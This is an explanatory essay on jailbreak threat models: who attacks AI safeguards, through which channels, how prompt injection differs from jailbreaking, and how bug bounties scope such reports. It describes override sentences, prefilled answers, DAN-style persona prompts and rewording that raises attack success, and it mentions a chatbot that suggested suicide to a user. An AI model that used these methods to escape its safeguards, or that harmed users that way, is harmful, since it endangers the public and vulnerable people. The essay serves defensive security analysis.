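# Jailbreak threat models: who attacks an AI model's safeguards, through which inputs, and when defence is worth its cost

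## What a jailbreak threat model has to specify

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do something its safeguards exist to prevent. Most of these models are large language models (LLMs), which generate text and increasingly operate other software. According to MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, an attacker may want an answer the model would otherwise withhold, data it should not reveal, or the use of tools it can reach. These aims differ greatly in the damage they can do, and the wording of the input often does not show which one the attacker has. Security engineers handle this uncertainty by writing a threat model, which states who might attack a system, by what route and for what purpose. Without one, it is hard to tell a jailbreak that endangers the public from one that costs a shop a few cents.

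### Safeguards, parties and input channels

A safeguard is anything that serves to stop harmful use of a model. The developer, the company that trains the model and sets its outermost rules, trains it to refuse certain requests. Classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models, check inputs or outputs and block those they flag as harmful. Access controls limit who may use the model, and monitoring lets staff catch misuse after it happens. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, sorts the technical safeguards by where they act: on the input before it reaches the model, in the instructions the model receives, in its training, during generation, or on the finished answer. It also distinguishes defenders who can alter the model's internals from those who see only its inputs and outputs. Developers can normally alter the internals, but a business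 that rents a model can do little more than filter text and write instructions.

Such a business is an operator, which is the company or person who builds a product on the model and writes its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the conversation). The user talks to the product or gives it tasks. A third party is anyone else whose text the model reads or who is affected by its actions. One person can hold two of these roles. For example, a programmer who reaches a model through its API (the interface for other software) is both operator and user, because they write both the system prompt and the chat.

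Text and images reach the model through input channels: the system prompt, the chat, an uploaded file, a web page, an email, or a tool's output. Not every channel is open to everyone. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described attacks in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. Anthropic added that people who build on the API could do this but people in the ordinary chat window could not, in a passage quoted in May 2025 by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security.

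The AI model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, or fragments of text, with tags to mark who supplied each part. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found, in work that Willison discussed in June 2026, that models identify the source of a passage more by its style than by its tag. When the researchers reworded attack texts to look less like the contents of a privileged tag, average attack success in their dataset fell from 61% to 10%, although a human reader would take both versions to mean the same thing. A threat model therefore has to establish who wrote each part from how the product works, because the AI model cannot reliably identify the author.

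Many products infer who wrote an instruction from the channel it arrives through. The researcher Johann Rehberger obtained the system prompt of OpenAI's January 2025 browsing agent, which told the agent to ignore any instructions on screen, "even from the user". This rule is crude and will sometimes make the agent ignore a legitimate request, but it means the model doesn't have to guess who wrote the text on screen.

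### Five questions

A usable threat model specifies who writes the input, whose rule it overrides, what the attacker wants, who is harmed, and what the attacker could do without the AI model.

Who the attacker can be depends on who writes the model's input. In his series of posts *Prompt injection*, Willison gave the example in 2023 of an assistant with access to private data. The arrangement is fine if the assistant's owner controls all of that data and knows that none of it contains bad instructions. Once the assistant reads the owner's email, anyone who can send the owner a message can write part of the assistant's input.

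A jailbreak threat model also has to specify who has authority over each rule. A retailer that tells its chatbot to discuss only furniture can drop that rule whenever it likes, but it has no authority to drop the developer's ban on help with weapons. Users set rules too. When a user sends an agent (a model that acts through tools, such as a browser or email) to book a train, the rule is that the agent should book the train and leave the bank account alone.

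A threat model has to specify both the attacker's aim and the harm, because the two can differ. A customer who uses the retailer's chatbot to do his homework means no harm, but the retailer still pays for the computing. Someone who talks a model out of its cautions about fasting may be the only person harmed.

A threat model must finally specify the baseline, meaning the tools, information and other models that the attacker has without the jailbreak. The jailbreak's uplift is what it adds to this baseline, and measuring it takes separate testing. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic understood the reason to be a jailbreak of Fable 5, and its reply, which Willison reproduced, was largely about the baseline. Anthropic wrote that the demonstration had found a small number of minor, already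 known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and it said the government's letter gave no specifics. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the government's report, denied that the testers had bypassed anything. She said they had asked the model to fix code, which is ordinary defensive work. The parties therefore disagreed about both the uplift and whether the input had overridden a rule.

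### One request in four places

Suppose a furniture retailer runs a shopping assistant on a rented model, and the assistant can browse the web and act in a customer's account. A sentence telling the model to disregard its rules and do whatever the text after it asks could arrive (a) in the retailer's own system prompt, (b) in a customer's chat, (c) in a web page the assistant reads while working for a customer, or (d) in a request from a thief who has stolen the retailer's API key, the secret string that identifies a paying account to the developer's servers.

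| | (a) System prompt | (b) User's chat | (c) Web page | (d) Stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The retailer | A customer | An outsider who controls the page | A thief posing as the retailer |
| Whose rule it overrides | The developer's | The retailer's, perhaps also the developer's | The customer's and the retailer's | The developer's |
| What the attacker wants | Fewer refusals in its own product | A discount, free computing or a forbidden answer | The customer's data, or an action in the customer's name | Forbidden answers, free of charge and under another name |
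| Who bears the harm | Mostly the retailer | The retailer; the public if the answer is dangerous | The customer | The retailer; the public if the answer is dangerous |
| What the attacker could do without the model | Rent a different model | Ask another chatbot, which cannot grant the discount | Little, with no other way into the account | Run an open-weight model, at his own cost |

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and remove its safeguards. If such a model is good enough for their purpose, the thief and the customer seeking a forbidden answer get less uplift from a jailbreak. An open-weight model doesn't help the outsider behind the web page, who needs the assistant that has the customer's account open.

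The system prompt is an unusual place for a jailbreak because the only rules it can override there are the developer's. None of the retailer's instructions take priority over the system prompt, and the retailer could delete any rule of its own that it disliked. The harm falls mostly on the retailer unless it uses the product with weakened safeguards against its customers or outsiders.

The thief's case shows that the channel doesn't establish who wrote the sentence. He writes in the system prompt, just as the retailer does, and the developer's records show the retailer's account. The retailer also pays for the stolen usage whether or not the model follows the sentence, and the remedy for that harm is to cancel the key. A classifier that blocked the sentence wherever it appeared would treat all four cases alike, so it would be right about some of them only by chance.

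### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Practitioners use two overlapping terms for these cases, "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking", and disagree on how they relate. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. His definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, describe prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins untrusted user input to a trusted prompt written by the application's developer, and jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters inside the model itself. Under these definitions, an attack is not prompt injection unless trusted and untrusted strings are joined. He named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database executes it.

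By that test, the web page is a clear case of prompt injection. Attacks through the system prompt or the stolen key cannot be prompt injection, because one author controls the whole text. The customer's chat could be prompt injection or a jailbreak depending on his goal, though he might use the same sentence for either. If he talks the assistant into a discount, he has overridden the retailer's trusted prompt, which is prompt injection. If he extracts an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse, he has jailbroken it.

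Willison's usage makes it easy to see that someone's trusted instructions are under attack and that the operator's design created the opening. It is less helpful for judging harm, because "jailbreaking" in his sense covers both a retailer tinkering with its own product and a thief with a stolen key. The two categories also overlap in practice. The programming site Real Python points out that content planted by an attacker can itself contain jailbreak framing.

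The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, defines prompt injection differently. Its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, the first entry in its 2025 list of risks for LLM applications, applies the term whenever user prompts alter a model's behaviour or output "in unintended ways". The entry's Japanese translation, *LLM01:2025 プロンプトインジェクション (Prompt Injection)*, classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the attacker's input makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. The American standards agency NIST had also classed jailbreaking as prompt injection in a report that Willison reviewed in January 2024, and he called this a misclassification.

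The wide usage is practical for an engineer securing an application, because it puts every input that can change the application's behaviour under one heading, including text that no human can see. But it does not specify whose intentions count. In the system prompt case, the retailer intends the change and the developer does not, and the phrase "unintended ways" does not settle which of them matters. The single heading also makes it easy to miss that the remedies fall to different parties. According to the OWASP entry, safeguards in the system prompt and in input handling reduce prompt injection, while preventing jailbreaks takes continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. An operator can add the safeguards itself but has to wait for the developer to update the model.

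In October 2025, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, described prompt injection more narrowly, as attackers hiding malicious instructions in websites, emails or other sources. Willison quoted this description with approval. It fits the web page case but not the other three.

The definition of "prompt injection" affects how one reads the incident statistics. OWASP published a new edition of its list of LLM risks in August 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reported that prompt injection ranked first for the third year running despite relatively few recorded incidents. That low count would be some comfort to people who use agents if the term covered only planted web pages, but if it covered every input that makes a chatbot misbehave, the count would more likely be low because nobody records such incidents.

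### What research papers usually specify

Papers on jailbreak techniques commonly include a threat model that covers the attacker's access and the refused answer the attacker wants. In a typical example from Xu and colleagues, a black-box attacker can send prompts, read the responses and adapt, while a white-box attacker can also inspect the model's parameters. The attacker's goal is to get harmful output that violates the safety policy, with as little effort and across as many prompts and models as possible.

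They then define success formally. Start with a harmful prompt $P_{harm}$ that the model $M$ would normally refuse. The attacker applies a transformation $T$ to obtain the jailbreak prompt

$$P_j = T(P_{harm}),$$

and the model returns a response $R = M(P_j)$. The jailbreak succeeds if

$$Judge(R, P_{harm}) = true,$$

that is, if the response fulfils the intent of the original request. The judge compares the response with the original prompt because the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition.

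The function's only inputs are the request and the response. Given the same two inputs, it returns the same verdict for the retailer, the customer and the thief, whether the answer is available in any library or exists nowhere else.

*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the obstacles in more detail. The attacker gets one prompt per attempt, knows nothing of the system prompt or the filtering rules, and faces input filters, trained refusals and output controls in turn. The content sought ranges from misinformation and hate speech to privacy leaks and malicious code. Each of these would hurt different people, but the threat model only lists them.

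The terminology adds to the difficulty. In *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) and *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026), the "victim" is the model under attack. *The Art of the Jailbreak* counts a jailbreak as successful when the model gives explicit or actionable information in one of 14 categories of cyberattack. This definition of success does not mention the owner of the computer that the cyberattack would reach.

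This is defensible for the papers' own purpose, which is to compare attack techniques. A fair comparison requires equal attacker access, and the identity of an eventual victim makes no difference to it. But it is a mistake to read the resulting success rate as a measure of danger. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns against this because automated evaluators score a response against a criterion and do not test whether it could facilitate harm. The study is small, with three open-weight models and 50 prompts, but this warning does not depend on the sample.

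Some papers go further. *To Survive, I Must Defect* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who acquires harmful knowledge with very little learning effort and then uses it to commit crimes, with consequences for both society and the model's provider. It also touches on the baseline, remarking that some attackers lack the resources to run an open-weight model themselves. A jailbreak of a hosted model would matter most for these attackers. However, the paper uses the remark to justify studying black-box access, and its reported success rates, over 95% on models such as GPT-4o, do not distinguish these attackers from others.

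The baseline also appears in discussions of research ethics. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) defends publishing new jailbreaks by pointing to the many that already exist, to uncensored models and to fine-tuning (further training that can remove refusals). *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) advises anyone disclosing a weakness to consider whether the information "materially reduces the effort, expertise, or resources" needed to exploit it. Both passages compare the attacker's means before and after a jailbreak is published, but neither addresses what the attacker gains from the model's answer.

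## Bypassing safeguards in one's own session or one's own system

The furniture retailer doesn't break into anything when it puts a jailbreak in its own system prompt, and much the same is true of someone who jailbreaks a chatbot at home to hear it swear. Many security teams don't treat such cases as vulnerabilities, and they have a good argument, provided its assumptions hold.

### The argument

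The argument has three factual premises and one premise about what safeguards are for:

1. One party writes every input that the model receives.
2. Only that party sees the outputs, and no other system acts on them.
3. That party bears every consequence of what the model does.
4. A safeguard against jailbreaks is worth its cost only if it protects someone other than the person who bypasses it.

If the first three are true, a jailbreak does not override anyone else's interests. If the fourth is also true, mitigating jailbreaks in such a system is not worthwhile.

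The premise about inputs secures consent. If a stranger wrote part of what the model read, the party that suffers the consequences did not choose them. The premise about outputs excludes most harm to other people, because an answer that nobody else reads and no software executes will rarely hurt an outsider. Some harm to others can still occur when both premises hold, for example when a firm rejects a job applicant because of an answer that the applicant never sees. The premise about consequences excludes these remaining cases.

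The last premise is a value judgement, and people who think a company should sometimes protect users from their own requests will reject it. Another objection is that the developer also has an interest, since the jailbreak overrides its rule. That interest is mostly in its reputation and legal position, which an answer seen by only one person doesn't threaten. The argument no longer applies once a screenshot circulates, because the output has then left the session.

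### The comparison with self-XSS

Web security has a similar case. In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker gets a website to deliver code to another visitor, whose browser then runs it with that visitor's login. In self-XSS, only the user can deliver the code to their own browser, for instance by typing it into the developer console. The user is already logged in and could do by hand whatever the code does, so companies generally don't pay for reports of self-XSS.

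Google similarly gives no reward for reports that a blog's owner can run JavaScript on their own blog. It also hosts untrusted content on separate domains, and doesn't count running a script there as a bug unless someone shows that it affects sensitive user data. A blog's owner is comparable to an operator, since both are supposed to control what their page or product does.

The comparison has limits, though, because the party who enters an input may not have written it. Fraudsters persuade people to paste code into their own browser consoles by promising a hidden feature, and some browsers now show a warning before the paste goes through. The same trick works with a prompt that someone copies from a forum into an assistant with access to their email. The argument therefore holds only if the party who enters the input chose the words and understood roughly what they would do.

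A more important difference between self-XSS and a jailbreak is what the attack can obtain. Self-XSS gains a person little because the website's servers still check each request, so code in the browser can't withdraw more money than the account allows. A jailbreak bypasses the model's refusal, which was the check. If the model then gives instructions for a weapon, only a classifier, if the developer has added one, can still block them. The comparison therefore fits an operator's rules about its own product much better than a developer's rules about harm to others.

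### A firm alone with its files

Operator self-jailbreaking is the case in which an operator bypasses the safeguards of a system that it runs itself. (Research on reasoning models also uses "self-jailbreaking" for a model that reasons its way out of its safety training, with no attacker involved.)

Suppose a surveying firm rents a model to label 40,000 old site reports by year, place and type of building. The firm's own staff wrote every report, one engineer runs the job, and only the firm uses the index that the labels go into. The system prompt tells the model to return only labels. When the engineer wants summaries instead, he leaves the system prompt unchanged and adds a line to the batch telling the model to disregard its instructions.

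It hardly matters whether the line works, because the engineer can open the configuration file and delete the original instruction. The firm could repeat the prompt's rules, test the prompt against known jailbreaks, or add a classifier that looks for attempts to override it. These measures would protect nobody against the engineer, since he has the authority to remove them. The classifier would also have to process 40,000 reports, and it would probably stop a few harmless ones, such as a report that tells builders to ignore the previous instructions and follow the revised drawing.

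That report does give the firm one reason to work on the prompt. If the model treats a note meant for builders as one meant for the model, the label will be wrong. The firm can handle this as ordinary quality control, by checking a sample of labels and fixing errors. It doesn't need to prepare for someone who keeps rewording the attack until it succeeds.

The example also treats the firm as one person. Suppose an apprentice can submit reports but cannot edit the prompt, which tells the model to withhold clients' names from apprentices. The apprentice's interests then differ from the firm's, and a jailbreak would override a rule the firm set. Even here, the firm would do better to remove the names from the files that the apprentice's session can reach, because a jailbreak could not then reveal them.

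### What operators may change

The firm has full authority over its own instructions, but the developer's rules still apply to it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave, and its October edition separates fixed, root-level rules from defaults that users and operators can override. (OpenAI calls operators "developers".) In explaining its approach, OpenAI describes the fixed rules as a relatively small set, mostly prohibitions, alongside a larger set of defaults. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. A fixed rule bars the model from helping a user make a bomb, but the model should generally agree to insult a user who asks for it, because that only overrides a default against abuse.

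Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models similarly lets operators adjust default behaviour within limits Anthropic sets and includes a short list of hard constraints that apply whatever the operator writes.

Operators therefore rarely need a jailbreak. A firm that wants blunt criticism of its staff's drafts can ask for it in the system prompt. If an operator does use a jailbreak, either the model is refusing something the developer permits, or the operator wants something the developer does not let operators have. In the first case, the refusal is a fault in the model's training, and the useful response is to make the plain instruction work. Blocking the jailbreak would make the product worse for the operator without making anyone safer.

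An operator who wants to bypass a rule that the developer doesn't let operators change is in a different position, because developers reserve such rules mostly for cases where the harm would fall on people outside the session, such as help with building a bomb. Developers also know little about each operator, and a request from a harmless firm alone with its files may look exactly like one from a firm with worse intentions. Some operators will therefore be bound by a rule that protects nobody in their case. This is a good reason to keep the list of fixed rules short, but not to eliminate it.

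### What companies pay bug hunters to find

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders to report security flaws and publishes rules on which flaws are in scope. These rules are evidence of what companies count as a vulnerability, though a company may exclude a flaw for reasons unrelated to how harmful the flaw is.

Google came close to adopting the own-session argument as a rule in its October 2023 criteria for rewarding AI bug reports. The criteria excluded using a product to generate violative, misleading or false content "in your own session", with jailbreaks as the example. They included prompt injections that a victim cannot see and that change the victim's account or assets, as well as injections into tools whose responses are used to make decisions that directly affect victims.

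A year later, Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explained the exclusion. Jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact on users hard to assess. They are also hard to tell apart, so Google struggled to apply its rule of rewarding the first person to report a bug. And any model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, in which case it may be impossible to mitigate them all. Only the point about sessions bears on whether a jailbreak hurts anyone. The other difficulties would apply equally to a jailbreak that gave a stranger a working weapon design. Google also wrote that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects" and that it was working on better mitigations.

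Jailbreaks also fit awkwardly into the usual categories. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish security vulnerabilities, which are loopholes that need fixing, from abuse risks, which are often inherent in useful features and need protection against exploitation at scale. A model's readiness to follow unusual instructions is such a feature, and removing it would stop many jailbreaks but ruin the product.

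In October 2025 Google launched a separate reward programme for AI bugs and again excluded jailbreaks. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the company did not consider such a programme "the right format for addressing content-related issues". TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quoted Google's request that jailbreaks be reported through the feedback function in each product instead. SecurityWeek also listed prompt injection among the exclusions, although attacks that modify a victim's account or data earn the programme's highest rewards. Google probably classifies reports by result, treating an injection as a content issue if it changes only the model's answer and as a security bug if it changes the victim's account.

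Microsoft stated the own-session test most plainly in its rules of late 2024, which excluded attacks that affect only the attacker or "generate content that is shown only to the attacker". Its *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026, now excludes prompt injection without a security impact "on users other than the attacker", as does its programme for the business version of Copilot. The newer wording no longer depends on who sees the content, but it still covers only harm to other users. It therefore leaves out harm to someone who has never used Copilot but receives a fraudulent letter written with it.

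In its severity classification for AI systems, Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if the attacker can take another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click on something first, the rating falls to important. Microsoft gives harmful content no severity rating and decides only whether to investigate it, considering how detailed the answer is and whether the information is available elsewhere. Content about chemical or biological weapons is in scope if it goes beyond what the public can readily find, even if only the person who reports it has seen it.

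OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its security bounty because, it says, model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". In March 2026, it opened a second public programme for safety and abuse (OpenAI, 2026). This programme accepts reports of third-party text that hijacks a victim's agent, provided the attack works at least half the time, but it also excludes jailbreaks. Its examples of unwanted reports are a model using rude language and a model returning information anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI also runs occasional private bounties for jailbreaks that produce dangerous biological content, so it evidently does not consider every jailbreak in a researcher's own session harmless.

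Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, looked at 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these, 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% mentioned AI issues in their policies. The researchers counted how many policies placed each type of flaw in or out of scope:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
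| Data access | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Only 11 policies took a position on jailbreaks, so the exact proportion means little. Still, it is fairly clear that companies reliably accept reports of flaws that expose one customer's data to another or put the company's own intellectual property at risk, and are much less consistent about accepting reports about what a model writes.

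Piao and colleagues found that, across all types of AI flaw, the most common reason for exclusion was a lack of demonstrable impact (eight times). Companies also said that the behaviour was expected (seven), that it was hard to reproduce (five), that they accepted the risk as low (four) or that they could not patch the flaw (two). Some of these reasons concern harm, and others concern what an engineer can do with a report. The study also found that most recorded AI incidents involved content safety, where the policies were least consistent. Harmful content can occur without a jailbreak, but the finding makes it hard to treat the exclusions as proof that such content does little damage.

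### The dispute over reporting

Scope rules also determine where a researcher can take a dangerous finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers who find serious jailbreaks often have nowhere safe to report them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. He used the company's safety address for such reports and attached redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

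The two also tried Google's feedback function. They could mark an answer as unsafe, but they could not describe the method behind it and got no acknowledgement. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must first be accepted and sign non-disclosure agreements, which stop them from publishing without consent. The agreements also leave it unclear whether researchers may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. The developer then grades the report against criteria the researcher cannot see.

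This complaint is compatible with the own-session argument, because the jailbreaks that most concern Barton-Cooper and Gleave could help someone hurt the public. But the session is a poor test of scope, because a responsible researcher always demonstrates a jailbreak in their own session. A rule that excludes everything done there will exclude jailbreaks that help someone make a chemical weapon along with those that only make a chatbot rude. A company has to consider what would happen if someone used the output, as Microsoft does when it decides which harmful content to investigate.

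Some of Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint is too sweeping. They warn that legal protection for good-faith research may not clearly cover jailbreaks, but OpenAI extends its protection to research on model issues and provides a form for reporting them. They also write that no frontier developer other than OpenAI and Anthropic offers a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, but Microsoft, if it counts as a frontier developer, takes reports of harmful content through its researcher portal. However, providing a form doesn't commit a company to fixing anything, and Barton-Cooper's experience with xAI suggests that reports sent to a company's address can go unanswered.

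They also dispute Google's claim that these problems take long-term work to fix, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both sides could be right, because a company may be able to close the route that one researcher found even if it can never close every route, and closing that one is enough to resolve most bug reports.

Anthropic took a more open approach in 2026, after the US government's intervention over Fable 5, when it set up a programme for jailbreaks that get cyberattack assistance out of that model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement, publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. Anthropic does not pay for these reports, and its programme for weapons-related jailbreaks remains closed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside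 pressure, which fits the timing. There may also be a better reason, which is that companies can patch software once an attack on it becomes public, but there is no equivalent way to protect a population from a pathogen. Even so, that would justify keeping the dangerous answers secret for longer than the general outline of the technique.

### Where the premises fail

A harmless jailbreak can become harmful without any change to its wording, for example if the output reaches other people. Microsoft (2024) treats harmful content shown to a single user as an isolated incident of limited harm, and as more severe if the system then takes automated actions or produces content that others can see. It therefore holds that jailbreaks "should not have an incident severity of their own" and rates the whole event by its consequences.

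That approach is sound, but an output "shown to a single user" may later reach other people. Microsoft lists ransomware among the things a jailbroken model might generate, and ransomware does its damage after the user has copied it out of the chat. The premise about outputs holds only if they stay where they are, which is far harder to guarantee than that one person sees them first. The surveying firm meets this condition as long as its index remains internal. If it later publishes the index for house buyers, a wrong label could cost a buyer money.

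A jailbreak can also harm outsiders who neither write the model's inputs nor read its outputs. Suppose a letting agency runs a model over tenant files that its own staff wrote, and only they see the results. If they jailbreak the model to make it guess which tenants are ill, and then decline to renew those tenants' leases, the tenants lose their homes. Hardening the agency's system prompt would not help them, because the agency controls it. Their protection has to come from the developer's rules or from the law.

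Stolen credentials undermine the assumption that only one party is involved. As with the retailer's stolen key, the developer sees only the account. Microsoft publicised such a case in early 2025 while suing members of a group it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, the group collected customers' credentials exposed in public sources, used them to get into accounts with its AI services, altered what those services would do, and resold the access. The group also gave buyers instructions for producing harmful content, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

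None of the factual premises was true in that case. The account holders did not write the inputs, the images left the session, and the people in them bore much of the harm. Better system prompts would not have protected the customers, because anyone who holds a key can send their own prompt. Customers can protect themselves by keeping keys out of public code, replacing any that leak, and setting spending limits and alerts. The people in the images depended on the service's own safeguards, which the group had to get around. A developer therefore takes a risk if it relaxes its fixed rules for an account merely because the owner is trustworthy, since anyone who steals the key also gets the relaxed rules.

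OpenAI's 2023 bug bounty reflected this division of labour. TechTarget reported that it covered exposed API keys but excluded the content of prompts and responses unless that content had a further security impact that OpenAI could verify. A leaked key is a discrete fault that someone can fix the same day.

Operators are more likely to overlook the arrival of outside content than any other change. A year after the surveying firm sets up its labelling job, it might start feeding in reports from contractors. The system prompt stays the same and the job runs as before, but a contractor now writes part of the input, and he may want his own defective work labelled as sound. The line that the engineer once added to save himself a minute would now help the contractor at the firm's expense. The firm was right not to harden the prompt when it made that decision, but the people who add the new reports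 may not know that anyone ever made it. Adding a note beside the prompt to record that the system relies on staff being the only authors would take almost no effort.

Shared storage can have the same effect inside a firm that admits no outside content. If a model saves its answers to a common folder and later reads that folder while working for someone else, the first person's output becomes part of the second person's input. An instruction that an employee tries out in what he thinks is his own session may still be in the folder when a colleague's assistant opens it the next day. SecurityWeek reports that Google's 2025 programme covers a related danger, attacks that persistently manipulate a victim's AI environment.

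## Role-play overrides and harm to the user

A role-play override is a prompt that gives the model a character or a fictional frame in which its usual rules supposedly don't apply. Many people write such prompts for fun, but a person in a mental health crisis can also use one to get around a safeguard they need. This calls into question the case for leaving people alone in their own sessions, which rests on the assumption that a safeguard is worthwhile only if it protects someone else.

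### Why a persona can weaken refusals

Researchers still explain jailbreaks using the idea of competing objectives, from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and stay safe. These objectives agree on most requests, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict.

A persona prompt works against a model's safeguards in two ways. First, it gives detailed instructions on how the character behaves, and training has taught the model to follow instructions that look harmless. Second, it gets the model to begin its answer in the character's voice. A refusal is then unlikely, because refusals rarely follow such openings in the text the model learned from. Wei and colleagues found both features in "DAN", a persona prompt that was widely shared at the time.

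The researchers checked the explanation by altering attacks to see whether the effect disappeared. One attack dictated a cheerful opening for the answer. When they replaced that opening with a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. Another attack banned the phrases that refusals usually contain. When they reversed those rules, the attack failed on every prompt in the set.

Wei and colleagues also described mismatched generalization, in which a model understands an unusual kind of request that its safety training never covered. Attacks based on competing objectives and mismatched generalization drew on-topic answers to over 96% of the harmful requests tried on models including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, though the researchers did not grade the answers for accuracy. They argued that making models larger would not resolve competing objectives, because the conflict lies in what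 developers train the model to do.

This account has lasted, but it is still a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it prominent and adds that researchers don't yet sufficiently understand why safeguards fail under particular attacks.

The reported success rates have become outdated much faster than the explanation. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested jailbreak prompts from public forums and found some that worked 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT that November, about 71% of the prompts worked less than 10% of the time. But changing 10% of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48% to 86%. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the related hypothesis that attacks a model resists individually can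 succeed in combination. A famous persona script will therefore probably fail on a 2026 model, but that failure is only weak evidence that the model would resist a reworded persona or one used as part of a longer attack.

### Who writes the prompts, and why

Between December 2022 and December 2023, Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. They counted 1,405 as jailbreaks. Personas were one of several techniques used. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 79% of which shared only one, but 28 accounts kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days and produced about nine each. From September 2023, most new jailbreaks appeared on websites that collect prompts for others to use, so the person who enters a persona prompt may not have written it.

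*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) gives some idea of why people jailbreak models. It draws on 28 interviews with people who were prominent in online discussions of jailbreaking in the weeks after ChatGPT's release, including professors, software developers, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Most did it for fun, and curiosity was also common. Many also worried about what the technology might do and wanted the public to see how easily its restrictions fail. Some hoped for attention on social media or a job. A few treated it as a game, with goals such as getting the model to explain how to raise the dead.

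These interviews can't show that jailbreakers in general are harmless. The researchers recruited people who shared their work openly, and they acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess to a crime. They also defined the activity they studied as non-malicious, which excluded anyone with worse motives. Such people don't need much skill to jailbreak a model. According to Inie and colleagues' summary of *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), in which 92 people wrote jailbreak prompts, participants without technical training could jailbreak models effectively, although those who rated their own knowledge higher tended to do better.

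One interviewee asked "who cares, right?" if you get a private chatbot to produce something rude and only you see it. Inie and colleagues add that someone who has spent twenty turns goading a model into a toxic answer is unlikely to be shocked by it.

The own-session argument is fair for a hobbyist. But another interviewee was testing a counselling chatbot and had told it about some ordinary problems when it suggested, unprompted, that he kill himself. Inie and colleagues therefore sort harms by whether the person sought the outcome as well as by who suffers it, and their interviewees mentioned suggestions of self-harm under both headings. The argument is persuasive when the person sought the outcome and can cope with it, but much less so otherwise.

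### Removing the frame

A useful test for any role-play request is whether the harm would remain without the fictional frame. This test separates four cases that can look alike in a chat log.

| Case | Would the harm remain without the frame? | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction that stays fiction | There is no harm to begin with | Write the story |
| A persona the operator has licensed | Usually there is none | Play the part within the developer's rules |
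| Fiction around information that works outside it | Yes | Treat it like the plain question |
| A frame that leads a vulnerable person to harm | Yes, if the frame hides a dangerous request; perhaps not, if the person believes the fiction | Withhold the dangerous information, or leave the role, and offer help |

When a user asks for a pirate captain who threatens his crew, the threats are aimed only at fictional characters. Refusing such requests hinders writers and protects no one. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees wanted a fight scene between Tom Bombadil, from Tolkien's novels, and the Marvel character Drax, but got a story in which they discussed their feelings and hugged. He found it very funny, though a novelist who needed the fight scene might be frustrated.

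Using a persona that the rules permit is not a jailbreak. If the maker of a horror game tells the model in the system prompt to play a cruel jailer, and the model developer's rules allow cruel characters, the player is using the product as intended. A classifier that looked for persona prompts would flag the product itself. A permitted character can still harm a particular user. In *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, Thubron mentions a lawsuit against the companion service Character.ai over the death of a 14-year-old. The suit claims that he killed himself after becoming obsessed with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character.

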